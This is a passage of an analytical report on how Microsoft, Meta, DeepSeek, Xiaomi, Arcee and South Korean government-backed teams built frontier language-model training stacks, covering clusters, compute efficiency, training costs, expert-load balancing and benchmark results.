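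By October 2026, four months after launching MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2. The model has 80 billion active parameters and 2.8 trillion in total, making it more than twice the size of its predecessor, MAI-Base-1. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), citing Business Insider, Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computation to train.

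Microsoft made this comparison in private, using what it knows about OpenAI's models, so outsiders cannot check it. The comparison also covers only the ability to predict text, not the finished products. Suleyman also claimed that the model needed a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model, but he did not say which DeepSeek model. If he is right about OpenAI, Microsoft reached the frontier in pre-training about 31 months after Microsoft AI began. In November the company announced more models (*Microsoft AI's Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance (2026)*).

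### Meta's nine-month rebuild

Meta had trained large models for years before it started over. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, critics accused it of training on test questions, which one of its AI executives denied. Later that year Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. Its new AI organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, dates from June 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rebuilt the AI team from scratch and that the repeated changes unsettled the staff.

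Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta says it had rebuilt its pre-training stack over the previous nine months, so the work began around July 2025, soon after the lab formed. This nine-month figure leaves out little of the team's history, unlike xAI's four-month figure. But the team could use Meta's existing clusters, data and engineers, and Meta had already spent the $14.3 billion that brought it the lab's chief and a stake in a data supplier.

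It is unclear how much of its training stack Meta replaced. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company claims to have rebuilt its "AI stack from the ground up". The technical description lists improvements to the model's architecture, optimisation and data selection, but does not mention a new training framework or cluster. The nine months may therefore show how quickly an experienced company can develop a better training recipe rather than build the infrastructure.

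Meta claims that its new recipe can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. It trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to the results and calculated how many FLOP each recipe needs to reach a given level of performance. The resulting figure is similar to Microsoft's efficiency gain, and it doesn't measure how well the stack uses its chips. A cluster with an MFU of 10% and one with 40% would get the same result, because the method counts operations rather than hours. Meta doesn't report MFU or goodput for Muse Spark.

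The figure is also extrapolated from small models, and gains at that size often shrink at larger scales, so the saving at full size could be lower. Maverick was a year old, and some of the improvement probably reflects what the whole field had learned in that year. Meta says Muse Spark's recipe was also much more efficient than those of the leading base models available for comparison, but the text of its post does not name them.

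*Life After Llama* reports that, when Muse Spark appeared, it led on some health and multimodal tests (which combine text with images) but fell short in coding and in longer tasks that a model carries out on its own. Meta admitted both weaknesses. Social Media Today's article, which credits the model with leading results on most of the important tests, is therefore too generous. By these accounts, the rebuild brought Meta close to the frontier in some areas after nine months, but not in the work its competitors were concentrating on.

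Meta described Muse Spark as a first step on a "scaling ladder", meaning a sequence of releases rather than the set of test models that Microsoft calls a ladder. Meta uses each generation to confirm that the recipe works before training a larger one, as Fortune (2026) explains. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July 2026, three months after the first version. The shorter interval could mean that the new stack had made Meta faster, but such an update can also reuse the previous pre-trained model and change only the later stages of training.

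## DeepSeek and Xiaomi: experience built in-house and experience hired

Two Chinese companies seem to have caught up much faster than Microsoft or Meta, but both drew on earlier experience. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had already run large GPU clusters for years. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that it considered comparable to GPT-4o. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, published its first MiMo language model in April 2025 and had the top-ranked open-weight model 17 months later. It hired a former DeepSeek researcher to lead its work on models.

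### High-Flyer's clusters

High-Flyer built a cluster of 10,000 A100 GPUs, Fire-Flyer 2, in 2021, two years before DeepSeek existed. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, An, Bi and colleagues (2024) thank colleagues at both companies for four years of design, construction and operation, so the work began around 2020. They also drew on experiments with an earlier cluster, Fire-Flyer 1.

High-Flyer did not design the cluster for large language models. Most of the models it had in mind were under a billion parameters and needed little memory, so it bought A100s as plug-in cards instead of NVIDIA's more expensive DGX servers, in which fast links connect all eight GPUs. It also gave each server one network card, while a DGX has nine. An and colleagues compare High-Flyer's cluster with a DGX cluster of the same size.

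| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication per GPU (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Power per server | 2.5 kW | 4.2 kW |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Relative price of network | 350 | 4,000 |

Overall, High-Flyer got about 84% of the speed for half the price. The prices are in arbitrary units, so the cluster's actual cost can't be calculated from them.

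The engineers had to write more software for the cheap hardware. NVIDIA's communication library ran slowly on these servers because their AMD processors lacked a feature that speeds up transfers between GPUs and network cards, so the engineers wrote a replacement called HFReduce. Each GPU copies its gradients to the server's ordinary memory, the processor adds them up, and the servers exchange the sums. In tests with up to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NVIDIA's library.

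They also wrote a training framework, a job scheduler and a file system, 3FS. 3FS can save a checkpoint in a few seconds, so training jobs typically save one every five minutes. Reka sometimes needed half an hour to save one. The scheduler can interrupt a job, give its machines to another and resume it later, and it tests every machine once a week. Several dozen developers worked on this software, and An and colleagues put the developers' cost at a fraction of the cost of the servers.

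When High-Flyer turned to large language models, it connected the GPUs in pairs with fast links, which the designers had left room for. These links caused about 43% of the GPU errors recorded on the cluster. The cluster still scaled fairly well. With 16 times as many GPUs, a model with 16 billion parameters trained 12.2 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 76%. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, An and colleagues report an efficiency of 91% with eight times as many GPUs, but their step times of 64.1 and 9.7 seconds give only about 82%.

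All these measurements come from the company. Even if some are too favourable, DeepSeek clearly started with a working cluster, its software and people who had run both for years.

### How DeepSeek-V3 coped with slower links

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the links between GPUs in the same server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900.

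*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how HAI-LLM, the company's own training framework, dealt with this. It avoided tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links. It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts across groups of 64 GPUs. Microsoft and Reflection AI could fit such a group in one rack with fast links throughout, but DeepSeek's servers had only eight GPUs each. Tokens therefore had to cross the slower network between servers, and the GPUs would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

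DeepSeek reduced this traffic by sending each token to experts in at most four servers. Each token crossed the network once per server, and links inside the server carried it to the right GPUs. DeepSeek also wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, in which a GPU calculates with one part of a batch while exchanging tokens from another. If communication and calculation take equally long, hiding all the communication doubles the speed. DualPipe kept two copies of the model's parameters because it fed data into the pipeline from both ends. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this duplication turned out to be unnecessary.

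DeepSeek ran all three of the large matrix multiplications in each layer in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), while Microsoft later used FP8 for two. FP8 covers a narrow range of values, so scaling a whole matrix to fit its largest value rounds many small values to zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an unusually large value affected only its own group. It also found that the H800 adds up FP8 products too imprecisely, with errors of up to almost 2% in a test. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums into 32-bit numbers at short intervals. In trials with two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

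During the full run, DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint because of instability, as Meta's engineers had done with OPT-175B.

DeepSeek gives the length of pre-training as 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on its cluster. The usual estimate of the computation provides a check:

6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 tokens ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

3.3×10^24 ÷ (2.664×10^6 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4×10^14 FLOP per second for each GPU

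That is about 34% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which the H800 shares. This is good but plausible, so the stated GPU-hours are credible. Reflection AI's Beam needed almost the same amount of computation and took about 3.2 million GPU-hours on chips with more than twice the peak speed. Newer chips are harder to use fully, and the two companies may have used 8-bit arithmetic to different extents, but DeepSeek's stack was clearly among the most efficient in this comparison.

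### What the $5.6 million covers

The widely quoted cost of DeepSeek-V3 is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. A rental price also excludes the salaries of the people who wrote the software. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of the company's R1 models, and the 5,000 GPU-hours of later training presumably don't include training that model.

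The cost of the experiments is unknown. Cottier assumed that a project takes two to five times as much computation as its final run, depending on the team's experience. If that holds for DeepSeek-V3, the project's computing cost was between $11 million and $28 million. DeepSeek could have run that many experiments. Fire-Flyer 2 can supply 87.6 million A100 GPU-hours a year. An A100 has only about a third of an H800's peak speed, but that is still enough for roughly ten runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

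Another group might repeat the run for $5.6 million if it had DeepSeek's finished code, data and settings, but developing those itself would have cost more.

### Xiaomi's team and its leader

Xiaomi's first MiMo model had only 7 billion parameters. It launched in April 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*). Xiaomi trained it from scratch on 25 trillion tokens (*MiMo*, 2025), which takes about a third as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3.

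Xiaomi used a standard design similar to those of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It followed DeepSeek-V3 in training the model to predict several tokens at once, and it used vLLM, an open-source program, to generate answers during reinforcement learning. Some of the training data came from other reasoning models, so MiMo was partly distilled. Xiaomi's engineers did write new tools for extracting mathematics and code from web pages, and a system that they say made reinforcement learning 2.29 times as fast.

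The models then grew quickly:

| Date | Model | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | MiMo-7B | 7 billion |
| December 2025 | MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 billion |
| March 2026 | MiMo-V2-Pro | over 1 trillion |
| April 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion |

The date of MiMo-V2-Pro comes from labindex, an unofficial directory. The other dates have better sources, including TMTPost's *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025) and The Standard's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks*.

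Luo Fuli leads the team. She had worked at Alibaba's research academy and, according to Tech Buzz China's *LUO Fuli (罗福莉)* (2026), joined High-Flyer and DeepSeek in 2022. She was one of the main developers of DeepSeek-V2, whose basic design DeepSeek-V3 kept. Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025) reports that she announced her new job on 12 November 2025, seven months after the first MiMo model. The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomis large model team* notes that she did not say when she had started. She was probably working with the team by October, because a paper from that month lists an F. Luo alongside several Xiaomi researchers. It is unclear what part, if any, she had in MiMo-7B.

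Much of the team was at Xiaomi before her announcement. Nine of the first ten authors listed on the MiMo-7B report have the same surname and initial as a core contributor to MiMo-V2.6. Xiaomi also had its own infrastructure staff. *Xiaomi MiMo-VL-Miloco Technical Report* (2025), on a related model, thanks the company's LLM-Core and CloudML teams for help with training infrastructure.

In spring 2026 Luo said her team had 100 people. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) lists 79 core contributors and 69 others, and acknowledges several more teams at Xiaomi. This group was much larger than the one that trained Imbue's model.

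Xiaomi's biggest technical step came between April and December 2025, when it went from a small dense model to a large mixture-of-experts model. Luo had helped DeepSeek build such models, and the timing is consistent with her experience having helped. But Xiaomi was also investing more in research and, according to media reports summarised in KrASIA's *Former DeepSeek researcher joins Xiaomi* (2025), planning a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The public record does not show how much of the progress was due to her, to the money, or to colleagues whose earlier employers are mostly unknown.

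Luo credits AI tools with some of the later speed. She asked everyone on the team to exchange at least 100 messages a day with OpenClaw, an AI agent, and claims they then did about 40 weeks of research in three or four weeks. That would make them at least ten times as productive, but she gave no measurement to support it.

### What went into MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 five months after MiMo-V2.5, but it probably did not repeat most of the pre-training. The two Pro models are the same size, and the older one was trained on 27 trillion tokens, the same number as in the newer model's text stage. Xiaomi then trained the newer model on 3 trillion more tokens that included images and sound. The smaller Flash model also has the same size as its predecessor and was trained on the same number of tokens.

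Most of the new work went into reinforcement learning, which cost $2.6 million for the Pro model. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, this covers only part of the project. Pre-training on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7.6×10^24 FLOP, which would cost around $12 million at DeepSeek-V3's speed and rental price.

For reinforcement learning, Xiaomi kept Megatron-LM as its training software and SGLang for generating attempts. It also used many published methods. One, from Moonshot AI's Kimi team, pauses unfinished attempts when a batch is full and continues them in the next step. Another makes the trainer consider the same short list of possible next tokens that the inference software used. Xiaomi cites both DeepSeek and Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 for this second method. The Microsoft report was only about three months old when MiMo-V2.6 came out.

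Xiaomi's engineers still had to add a lot to the open software. In each step, the model made about 25,000 attempts at 1,568 tasks, producing up to 3.7 billion tokens. Ray, the open program that distributed the work, normally opens a separate connection for each agent, so a single control machine would have run out of connections. The engineers therefore put many agents into each process. Some types of task took 66 times as long as others, so they wrote a scheduler to stop the quick ones from filling every batch. Even so, a late stage of the Flash run stopped because it ran out of memory.

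Xiaomi had earlier built the vision model in *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) with an image encoder borrowed from Alibaba. An image encoder is the part of a model that turns pictures into data the model can process. Borrowing one let the team release a vision model early, and by MiMo-V2.6 Xiaomi had replaced it with its own encoder, trained from scratch.

Xiaomi's own comparison shows how much the model improved. All scores are percentages.

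| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 19.0 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench 1.0.6 (office workflows) | 16.0 | 53.1 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Terminal Bench 4.0 (tasks on a command line) | 1.5 | 34.9 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 16.6 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

The new model is close to the other two in software engineering and ahead on office workflows, but far behind on the last test. There is independent evidence for its overall rank. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 46 points on its Intelligence Index, the highest score of any open-weight model on 21 September 2026. Grok 4.6 had 44 points on the same version of the index. (Its earlier score of 61 came from an older version with a different scale.)

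### What the starting dates leave out

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 less than two years after its founding, but more than four years after High-Flyer started work on Fire-Flyer 2. The longer period overstates the engineering time, since High-Flyer, a hedge fund, was not trying to build a large language model at first and used the cluster for other things. It is still the better guide for a new group that has neither a cluster nor people who have run one.

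Xiaomi's 17 months also leave out the time the team must have spent preparing its first model before April 2025. Some of the experience it used came from High-Flyer's clusters, through Luo and DeepSeek's publications. A company that follows the same route can skip much of the trial and error if someone else has already done it and the company can pay for the chips.

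## Arcee: a small company with rented chips and open software

Arcee AI, an American start-up of about 30 people, trained Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, and published its weights in January 2026. It had neither DeepSeek's years of running clusters nor Xiaomi's money. It rented the GPUs, adapted open training software and got its pre-training data from another company. Arcee AI's announcement, *Trinity Large*, puts the cost of the whole effort at $20 million.

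### From adapting models to training them

Arcee started in 2023 by customising other developers' open models for business clients. Tom's Hardware Italia's *C'è vita per l'IA open-source. Lo dice Arcee AI* reports that its founder and chief executive, Mark McQuade, had been an early Hugging Face employee, and that its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, had developed voice assistants for cars. Neither had the background in large models that Reka's founders brought from Google and DeepMind.

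According to Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, fine-tuning could not fix some failures because the underlying models lacked the necessary abilities. Clients also wanted to know where a model came from, and many American companies would not use Chinese ones.

Arcee's first trial was AFM-4.5B, a dense model trained on about 8 trillion tokens and released in July 2025. Even this trial took about 2.2×10^23 FLOP, roughly 70% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

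In the Interconnects interview *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, company leaders McQuade and Atkins say they decided to build a much larger model that same month. Arcee had 64 H100s at the time. Thirteen people worked on the new model every day, and the company largely stopped serving customers so that they could. Arcee says the project took six months, but it had already pre-trained one model before starting, so a group that had never done so would need longer.

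The team spent about two months choosing the model's design. It had no time to test every option, so it looked for methods that a respected lab had already used or that a paper had tested convincingly. For example, it chose an optimizer called Muon partly because Moonshot AI had just used it for Kimi. Arcee relied mostly on what other developers had published, whereas Reka had relied on instinct and Imbue on experiments.

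### Thirty-three days on 2,048 GPUs

Arcee trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models before the large one. It designed Trinity Mini to find problems cheaply, and added Trinity Nano because it had computing time to spare. The last column gives the usual estimate of the computation.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | GPUs | Pre-training time | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
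| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 512 H200s | just over 30 days | 6×10^22 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 512 H200s | about 45 days | 1.8×10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 2,048 B300s | 33 days | 1.3×10^24 |

Training Trinity Large thus took about two-fifths as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3. The newer B300 chips kept the run short. In VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, Atkins estimates that the run would have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips, and that competitors would have released new models by then.

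Arcee has not given an MFU figure in its accounts of the run, but the run's length allows an estimate:

1.33×10^24 ÷ (2,048 × 33 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.3×10^14 FLOP per second for each GPU

Arcee got about 10% of its B300s' peak 16-bit speed, counting time lost to failures, if that peak is about 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the figure Reflection AI used for its own chips. The same calculation gives 13% for Reflection AI's Beam and 17% for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1. Trinity Large sends each token to only 4 of its 256 experts, which makes it hard to keep the chips busy. Atkins also told Interconnects that the first ten days went badly. If the 33 days include those ten, the part of the run that produced the model reached between 14% and 15%.

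The $20 million covers computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models, presumably AFM-4.5B and the three Trinity models. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* attributes the whole sum to the 33-day run. That would be more than $12 per GPU-hour, compared with the $2 DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, and would leave nothing for staff or data.

McQuade says Arcee committed 65% to 70% of its capital to these models. VentureBeat's *Arcee aims to reboot U.S. open source AI with new Trinity models* reported total capital of $29.5 million, which fits that share. VentureBeat later put the total at just under $50 million, which would make the share about 40%. With either total, the company could hardly have afforded to repeat a failed run.

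### What Arcee wrote, borrowed and bought

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the stack. Others first developed almost every part of the stack.

| Part of the stack | Where it came from | What the team changed or added |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster and its operation | Prime Intellect, a company that supplies GPUs and training software | Spare machines, faster restarts, an alert when no step finishes within three minutes |
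| Pre-training data | DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data | A new way of mixing long documents |
| Training framework | TorchTitan | Many modifications, including support for fine-tuning |
| Optimizer | Muon, from Microsoft's open Dion code | More efficient handling of experts |
| GPU programs for calculating the loss | Liger Kernels, Cut Cross-Entropy | – |
| Balancing of experts | DeepSeek-V3's published method | A new update rule |
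| Tokenizer | An open library and DeepSeek-V3's rules for splitting text | Its own vocabulary of 200,000 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Prime Intellect's prime-rl and the open program vLLM | – |

Thirteen people could not have done all this alone. Seven of the 23 people named on the technical report's title page, including the first two, work for Prime Intellect. The appendix lists another 30 from DatologyAI. Prime Intellect also helped scale the training setup to 2,048 GPUs, so it is hard to tell Arcee's engineering from Prime Intellect's. Imbue had done much of this work itself, with help from its hardware suppliers.

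DatologyAI did an especially large part of the work, putting together a mix of 20 trillion tokens, of which Arcee used 17 trillion. More than 8 trillion tokens were synthetic, and most of these came from language models rewording selected web pages, for instance as questions and answers. This took clusters of up to 2,048 H100s, as many chips as the training run itself. Arcee therefore trained Trinity Large from scratch but partly on text written by other models, a practice Microsoft had deliberately avoided. For fine-tuning, Arcee also used instructions written by stronger models.

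Prime Intellect built its own model, INTELLECT-3, from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model pre-trained by Zhipu AI, the company that had sponsored GLM-130B. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning framework, practice tasks, sandboxes and GPU management. The project shows that a small company can build these later parts of the stack. It does not show whether the company could collect trillions of tokens or keep a pre-training run stable for weeks, and Trinity Large is much better evidence on both.

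### Collapsing experts

The first attempts to train Trinity Large looked healthy for about a trillion tokens. Then the model began sending far too many tokens to some experts and hardly any to others. The loss stopped falling and test results stopped improving.

Sirovatka and colleagues tracked the problem with a measure called MaxVio:

MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − average load) ÷ average load

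MaxVio is zero when all experts get the same number of tokens. At 3, the busiest expert gets four times the average. In the failed runs, MaxVio stayed low for a while and then rose sharply. The engineers lowered the learning rate and made two changes to normalization, the steps that keep the numbers inside the model within a stable range. Each change helped for a time, but the experts collapsed again.

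Part of the trouble may have come from the balancing method. In DeepSeek's version, each expert has a bias that makes the model more or less likely to choose it. After every step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones, always by the same amount. The biases can therefore never settle, because even a tiny imbalance causes a full-sized correction. Arcee's new rule makes the correction depend on the imbalance:

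correction = 0.0005 × tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) ÷ average load)

The tanh function is nearly proportional to its input for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. An expert with 1% more tokens than average gets a correction of about 0.00001, while one with twice the average gets 0.00048. The software averages successive corrections to smooth out noise.

The team had tried this rule only briefly, at very small scale, but time was short. It put the rule into the main run together with five other changes:

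- a small penalty for uneven use of experts within a single sequence
- six ordinary layers at the start of the model instead of three
- 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic
- a block on attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence
- a penalty on very large outputs from the last layer

The experts stayed balanced for the rest of the run, and the loss never jumped. Nobody knows which changes were necessary, because the team had no time to test them separately. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* calls the old balancing method the root cause, but Sirovatka and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. One of the six changes, a penalty on large outputs, can't have helped at first because a bug had set it to zero. The engineers turned it on later in the run, at a hundredth of the planned strength because higher values made training unstable.

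### New chips and long documents

Arcee was among the first to train a large model on B300s. Early test versions of PyTorch didn't fully support the chip, and later ones ran more slowly on it, so the engineers had to search through the versions, halving the range each time, to find one that worked well. Switching to a newer version later in the run made training about 5% faster. GPUs also failed intermittently, though firmware updates gradually reduced the errors. Atkins recalls the data centre taking the cluster offline to fix bugs.

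Other problems came from software rather than hardware. A rule for splitting long numbers into groups of three digits could take minutes to run on a single document with a very long string of digits. The team replaced it with three simpler steps that give the same result.

Long documents caused a subtler problem, because TorchTitan's usual method puts the remainder of a long document into the next sequences, so one batch can contain too much text from the same source. Arcee's engineers wrote a buffer that holds thousands of documents and takes pieces from them at random. After they added it before the last phase of the run, the gap between the worst part of a batch and the average shrank by a factor of about four. The data changed at the same time, so the buffer may not explain all of the improvement, but it also made training steadier in a small separate experiment.

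Arcee had moved its practice models, Nano and Mini, to its 64 H100s for fine-tuning and found this difficult, so it fine-tuned Trinity Large on the main cluster with the same framework it had used for pre-training. According to Atkins, reinforcement learning then used about half of the GPUs. This phase was short because pre-training had taken up most of the rented time.

### How good Trinity Large was

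When Arcee designed the model, its target was the base version of Zhipu's GLM-4.5, released in July 2025. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Arcee's model achieved competitive scores with about 2.5 times fewer active parameters. By Arcee's own figures, its base model roughly matched a leading open one from six months earlier.

The chat version available at launch, Trinity Large Preview, performed only about as well as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was then nine months old. Arcee released a reasoning version, Trinity Large Thinking, in April 2026. The table combines two comparisons, both based on company figures.

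| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Trinity Large Preview | Trinity Large Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 80.5% | 75.2% | 83.4% | 89.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 69.8% | 63.3% | 76.3% | 89.2% |

Further training raised the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 24% to 96.3%. The Decoder also notes that the model scored 91.9 on PinchBench, a test of AI agents, close to Opus 4.6's 93.3.

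Independent scores are less favorable. Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI* gives Trinity Large Thinking 11 points on version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, on the same or a very similar version, Xiaomi's open MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 and the closed Grok 4.6 scored 44. Those models are several months newer, but that explains only part of such a large gap.

An earlier score suggests that Trinity was closer to the leaders in spring. Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026), a weak source, relays a score of 31.9 from May. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 at the launch of version 4.0 of the index. If both scores are from that version, Trinity had a little over 60% of GPT-5.2's points. Trinity's score later fell to 11 because the tests got harder, and weaker models fall further behind on harder tests.

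*Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion in September 2026. Its American competitors in open models have far richer backers. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* names Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, which all have large investments from NVIDIA. Reflection AI has raised more than $2 billion, a hundred times what Arcee spent on its models.

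## South Korea's model contest: several teams with the same deadline

In 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to develop large language models that would not depend on foreign ones. It offered them chips and data, gave them the same deadlines, and planned to keep the best two. Because the teams worked at the same time, none had much newer chips or software than the others, an advantage Arcee had over EleutherAI. But they differed in money, staff and aims.

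### Rules and support

LG AI Research, the telecoms company SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI led the five teams. The Ministry of Science and ICT planned to evaluate them every six months, according to KBS World's Vietnamese-language report *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển*. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reports that teams could earn up to 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from expert judges and 25 from users in the first evaluation.

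The teams also had to develop their models themselves. ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026) quotes the ministry's definition, which requires the developer to design the architecture, build the dataset and train from newly initialised weights, so a fine-tuned foreign model does not qualify.

In the first half of 2026, the government supplied each team with 768 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. It planned to raise this to about 1,000 in the second half, which would cost roughly 40 billion won per team to rent for six months (Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026)). That is about 9,100 won per GPU-hour, or $6.50 at 1,400 won to the dollar. DeepSeek assumed $2 per GPU-hour for its older chips.

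At an MFU of 20%, a thousand B200s could do about 7×10^24 FLOP in six months. That is slightly more than Microsoft used for the final run of MAI-Base-1, but a team that used it all on one run would have no compute left for experiments or reinforcement learning.

### The first models

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. LG's K-EXAONE came first, with 33.6 points for benchmarks, 31.6 from the experts and the full 25 from users. SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced to the next round.

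All three teams had trained models before. LG cites more than five years of its own research in *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'*, though LG AI Research says in *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* that it had focused on relatively small models. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) used SK Telecom's earlier A.X 3.1 models, the larger of which had 35 billion parameters. Upstage had already developed Solar Pro 2, which it used to write training data for its new model.

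The figures for the new models come from *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026), *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The last row gives the usual estimate of the computation.

| | LG AI Research | SK Telecom | Upstage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | EXAONE, billions of parameters | A.X 3.1, up to 35 billion parameters | Solar Pro 2 |
| First contest model | K-EXAONE | A.X K1 | Solar Open |
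| Total parameters | 236 billion | 519 billion | 102.6 billion |
| Active parameters | 23 billion | 33 billion | 12 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | – | about 10 trillion | 19.7 trillion |
| Chips | – | 1,024, then 1,536 H200s | 480 B200s |
| Pre-training time | – | about 73 days | three months planned |
| Computation (FLOP) | – | 2.0×10^24 | 1.4×10^24 |

K-EXAONE scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index, seventh among open-weight models worldwide (The Korea Times, 2026). SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of DeepSeek-V3. A.X K1 was slightly better on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (89.8% to 88.4%) but much worse at answering questions about long documents (36.0% to 53.3%). Upstage's model beat OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b on Korean medical questions (84.4% to 75.8%) but did worse in programming (74.2% to 89.9%). SK Telecom's and Upstage's figures are their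 own measurements, and they suggest that both teams came close to good open models in some areas but had clear gaps in others.

### How the deadline shaped the models

SK Telecom had about four months for the whole project, and pre-training took up more than half of that. It therefore worked out how much computation it could do in the time and chose the model's size accordingly:

1,024 GPUs × 75 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.84×10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 2.55×10^24 FLOP

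The assumed speed per GPU came from DeepSeek's published efficiency, but SK Telecom's first configuration reached only 0.95×10^14 operations per second. At that speed, the planned computation would have taken about 300 days. The engineers had spread the experts over groups of 32 GPUs and relied on DeepSeek's DeepEP software. DeepEP works best with direct access to a fast network, which a rented cloud does not always provide.

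Using smaller groups of eight GPUs and twice as many pipeline stages made training 2.7 times as fast. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and a more efficient calculation of the loss brought the speed to 3.02×10^14. This was still a fifth below the planned speed, so SK Telecom added 512 GPUs a few days into the run.

The average over the whole run was lower still, at about 2×10^14 FLOP per second for each GPU (2.0×10^24 FLOP over 73 days on 1,536 GPUs), or roughly 20% of an H200's 16-bit peak. Failures, restarts and slower training on long texts could explain the difference from the test result. The test figure may also include arithmetic that the total for the run leaves out.

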